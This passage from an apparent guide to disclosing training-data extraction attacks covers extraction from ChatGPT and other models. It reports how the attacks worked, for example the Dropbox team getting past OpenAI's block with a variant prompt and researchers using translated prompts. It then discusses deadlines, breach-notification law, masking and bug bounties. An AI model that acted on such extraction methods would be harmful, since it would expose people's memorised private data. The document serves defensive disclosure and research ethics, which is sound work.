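OpenAI responded by blocking the prompts. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused when the outlet tried to repeat the attack. But *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how a Dropbox team got past the new filter with a variation of the original prompt and extracted memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI asked the team for a 90-day delay, confirmed the problem and extended its filter within five days of their report. The team's published examples, a software manual and a passage from the Bible, showed that the attack worked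 without exposing anyone's personal data.

### Why the software routine fits models badly

Blocking a prompt, like filtering outputs, leaves the memorised text in the model, and a test of the repair can easily miss it. The researchers who attacked ChatGPT took the 1,000 longest memorised passages it had produced and gave it the beginning of each in an ordinary prompt. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% exactly, while a closely related OpenAI model without the chat format completed 75%. A developer who tested only the chatbot with ordinary prompts might well wrongly conclude that the leak had been repaired.

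Translating the prompt can also bypass a repair. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages that led up to a real email address, phone number or Twitter handle and translated them into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The translated prompts still extracted some of the details, although the models had probably seen the passages only in English. Looser paraphrases worked much less well, even in English. So whoever tests the hospital's repair should try close translations of the original prompt.

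**Retraining takes longer than patching.** A software company can often correct a few lines of code and send everyone an update. The reliable way to remove memorised text from a model is to retrain it. The hospital could do this in little more than a day, but a large developer would need millions of GPU-hours. Ninety days is therefore far too long for the hospital to leave a patient's note online, and probably too short for a large developer to do much more than add a filter. Two deadlines would make more sense. The developer should block access to the leaked text within days, and the researcher can agree on a later date for publishing the method.

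A deadline doesn't guarantee a fix either. On 9 September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that they could extract long stretches of copyrighted books from the companies' models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Three of the four companies acknowledged the message. When the 90-day deadline passed on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The researchers published anyway, which seems right for books. Publishing the full method would have been much harder to defend if it had extracted medical notes.

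Nazare and colleagues made no formal disclosure, because all the models they tested had open weights and the problem was a general one. This is understandable, but even though nobody can recall open weights, a developer can still warn users, stop distributing the model and clean the data for the next version. The team that studied ChatGPT sent drafts to the creators of the public models it also tested. This takes almost no effort and seems the better practice.

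Several developers may share the flaw, because many models are trained on the same web pages and one attack may work on all of them. The finder then has to contact each developer separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found large differences in the information they collect. One OpenAI form has 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The paper also found little sign that AI developers pass reports on to competitors.

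The same researchers built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one set of answers into a standard report. It has six required fields, and the finder can download the report or send it to several developers and databases at once. They haven't yet measured whether this gets flaws repaired faster. Sending one report to many places could also spread leaked personal data. If the doctor attached the patient's note, every recipient would get it, so the shared version should contain only masked text.

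### Whether to tell the people in the data

Researchers seldom notify the people whose details they extract. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues contacted the one person whose partly masked details appear in a figure and got permission to use the example. Nazare and colleagues worked with 16,700 real email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles and did not try to identify or contact anyone.

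Researchers have decent reasons not to warn the people whose data a model leaks. They would first have to work out who each person is, which is a further intrusion. A message from a stranger saying that a chatbot can output the recipient's phone number could easily look like a scam. The researcher may also be wrong about where the model got the details.

A weaker reason is that the details are already public. The person in the GPT-2 figure had posted their contact information for a software project, but Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can still violate someone's privacy by repeating such details outside the context in which the person shared them.

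The developer is usually in a better position to tell the people affected. A hospital that trained a model on its records knows its patients' addresses and can explain what happened. A company that trained on billions of web pages often can't reach the people in them, but it can publish a notice and give them a way to ask. Developers don't need to notify anyone about harmless matches, such as a company's switchboard number. But if the model reveals a patient's HIV diagnosis, the hospital should tell the patient, who may want to complain, take legal advice or speak to relatives before the relatives find out some other way. If the model's weights are public, a warning may be the most useful help the hospital can still give.

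**The law may require an organisation to report a leak.** Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to the unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The responsible organisation normally has to notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it generally has to tell them too, without undue delay. It can make a public announcement instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

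It is less clear that memorisation counts as a breach of security. A developer could argue that no security measure failed, because nobody broke into the hospital's computers and the model was running normally when it produced the note. The hospital would be unwise to rely on this argument, because a stranger has still read a patient's diagnosis without permission. Even if the argument succeeded, the hospital would have to explain its legal basis for disclosing the diagnosis.

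An agreement with a researcher to wait 90 days doesn't suspend a hospital's legal duties to report a breach. The hospital should treat a credible report as a possible breach from the first day and ask its lawyers at once. In the US, the health privacy law HIPAA gives hospitals at most 60 days to tell patients about a breach of unsecured health information, which is shorter than the usual research delay.

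### Masking and checking extracted text

Maricato kept very little personal data from his test of email addresses and phone numbers. His program masked each one when measuring it, so the logs contained only strings such as "d\*\*\*@e\*\*\*.com". He published overall rates and a yes-or-no result for each document, and his released tool contains no real addresses or numbers. He chose the documents with a program that searched for any text in the format of an email address or phone number, so he never looked for a particular person.

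Masking everything so early makes it impossible to use the results to warn the people affected. An auditor working for the hospital could solve this by giving each leak a random case number. The hospital would keep the list linking case numbers to patients, and the auditor wouldn't need to know any names.

Partial masking can fail when the surrounding text identifies the person, as when a medical note describes a village vet with a rare disease. For medical notes, it is safer to publish the number of leaks or an invented example of the same kind of leak.

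The hardest case is a small test in which Diwan and colleagues asked VaultGemma for people's contact details and searched the web to see which were real. In their published example, they hid the email address and phone number but printed the person's full name and employer, along with screenshots of the public pages they had used, including a professional profile.

Some checking was necessary because a model can easily generate a plausible but fake phone number, and the checks turned up only information that was already public. But there was no need to print the name, since readers learn just as much from being told that two of 200 outputs matched real people. Printing the name also weakens the masking, because many employers build email addresses from employees' names.

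Only Google can check whether the details were in VaultGemma's training data. Diwan and colleagues could have sent the two outputs to Google privately, then published its answer or reported that it gave none. OpenAI did this kind of check for the GPT-2 study. Before contacting Google, Diwan and colleagues could also have searched a downloaded copy of public web text, as the team that studied ChatGPT did.

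Using outside services creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Nazare and colleagues sent the English passages, including the personal data, to a hosted Google service for translation, and sent search queries based on the translations to another company. They wrote their paraphrases with models on their own machines, which suggests they could have translated the passages there too. A hospital should insist on using its own machines for patients' notes. Nazare and colleagues were more careful about what they released, publishing their code but sharing the dataset only with researchers who sign an agreement.

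### What conferences require

Conferences have some power over how researchers handle leaks, because they can refuse to publish the work. For its 2027 security conference, USENIX asks reviewers to judge the ethics of the research and its implications, and the organisers may reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers expect established methods to need only a short discussion of ethics, and want authors and reviewers to concentrate on work with new or substantial risks.

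According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), USENIX required every paper submitted for 2026 to include a page analysing how the work could affect different groups of people. For 2027, USENIX requires an appendix on open science but only recommends one on ethics. Authors who extract personal data should still write the ethics appendix, because it is the natural place to say whether they told the developer about the leak, which people saw the unmasked text, and when they will delete that text.

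In recent years NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has asked authors to state in a checklist whether their work follows its code of ethics. Under the code, datasets should expose as little personally identifiable information as possible unless the people concerned have given informed consent. This applies directly to anyone who wants to release a collection of extracted text.

Both sets of rules apply late in the process. By the time a reviewer objects to how a researcher confirmed a leak, the researcher has already extracted the data. A hospital or university can do more good by reviewing the researcher's plan before anyone queries the model.

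### Legal risks for the finder

Researchers who test someone else's model can lose their account or face a legal threat. After the ChatGPT paper came out, the chatbot began to flag the paper's prompts as violations of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*. Yet IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* found nothing in OpenAI's usage policies at the time that forbade them. Someone who repeated the experiment to check the fix could have been accused of breaking a rule they could not have read.

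*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers lost access to their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. It adds that companies could sue researchers under US laws against unauthorised computer access and against getting round copyright protection. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

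"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. The company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. Some companies already had safe harbours in 2024, but most covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into an account. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal.

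A safe harbour doesn't protect a researcher from criminal charges, and a company can't waive its patients' or users' rights. A European researcher who stores extracted phone numbers still has duties under the GDPR, whatever the developer has promised.

Under the proposal, researchers who come across other people's data should also stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. That is good advice for the doctor who finds one patient's note. But if the ChatGPT team had followed it strictly, their study would have ended at the first phone number, and nobody outside OpenAI would have learned how much the model could reveal. The best compromise is probably to stop at the first real person's data, report it, and ask the developer for written permission to measure the rest. If the developer refuses, the researcher can often continue with harmless text, as Dropbox did.

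### Bounties and public databases

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay people who report security flaws. It is often hard to tell whether an AI developer's bounty covers memorisation. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's programmes accept "vulnerabilities", while OpenAI has a separate form for unsafe content. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but excludes one of them, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere. A memorised medical note could plausibly count as a security flaw, a privacy complaint or bad content.

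Dropbox set an encouraging precedent when it reported its findings to an OpenAI email address for disclosures and OpenAI confirmed them as vulnerabilities. That doesn't show that OpenAI would pay for such a report. Anyone who finds a leak should ask the company in writing whether it is in scope, and report it even if the answer is no.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, argued for reporting systems that accept a much wider range of AI flaws. FLARE-AI follows this approach. Its definition of a flaw includes any behaviour that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, even if nobody has exploited it, so someone who finds a leak wouldn't need to decide which category it belongs to.

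For a leak that affects several developers, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University may be a better choice than any one company's bounty program. According to the survey, the center accepts reports about any system, allows anonymity and helps coordinate the response.

A March 2026 record in AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, gives the result of an automated test of whether Google's model gemma-3n-E4B-it reproduces passages from its training documents (AVID, 2026). The model passed 225 of 256 trials. The record identifies the model, the test and the company that hosted it, which helps others to repeat the work. But it doesn't identify the passages the model reproduced or show whether the model would be expected to complete some of them without having memorised them, so the 31 failures could involve anything from famous lines to something more serious.

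AVID publishes records, but the survey found no sign that it coordinates repairs between developers. The doctor should therefore report the leak to the hospital first and submit a record to AVID only after the hospital has dealt with it. The record needs to identify the model version and explain how the leak occurred, but it should contain nothing from the patient's note.
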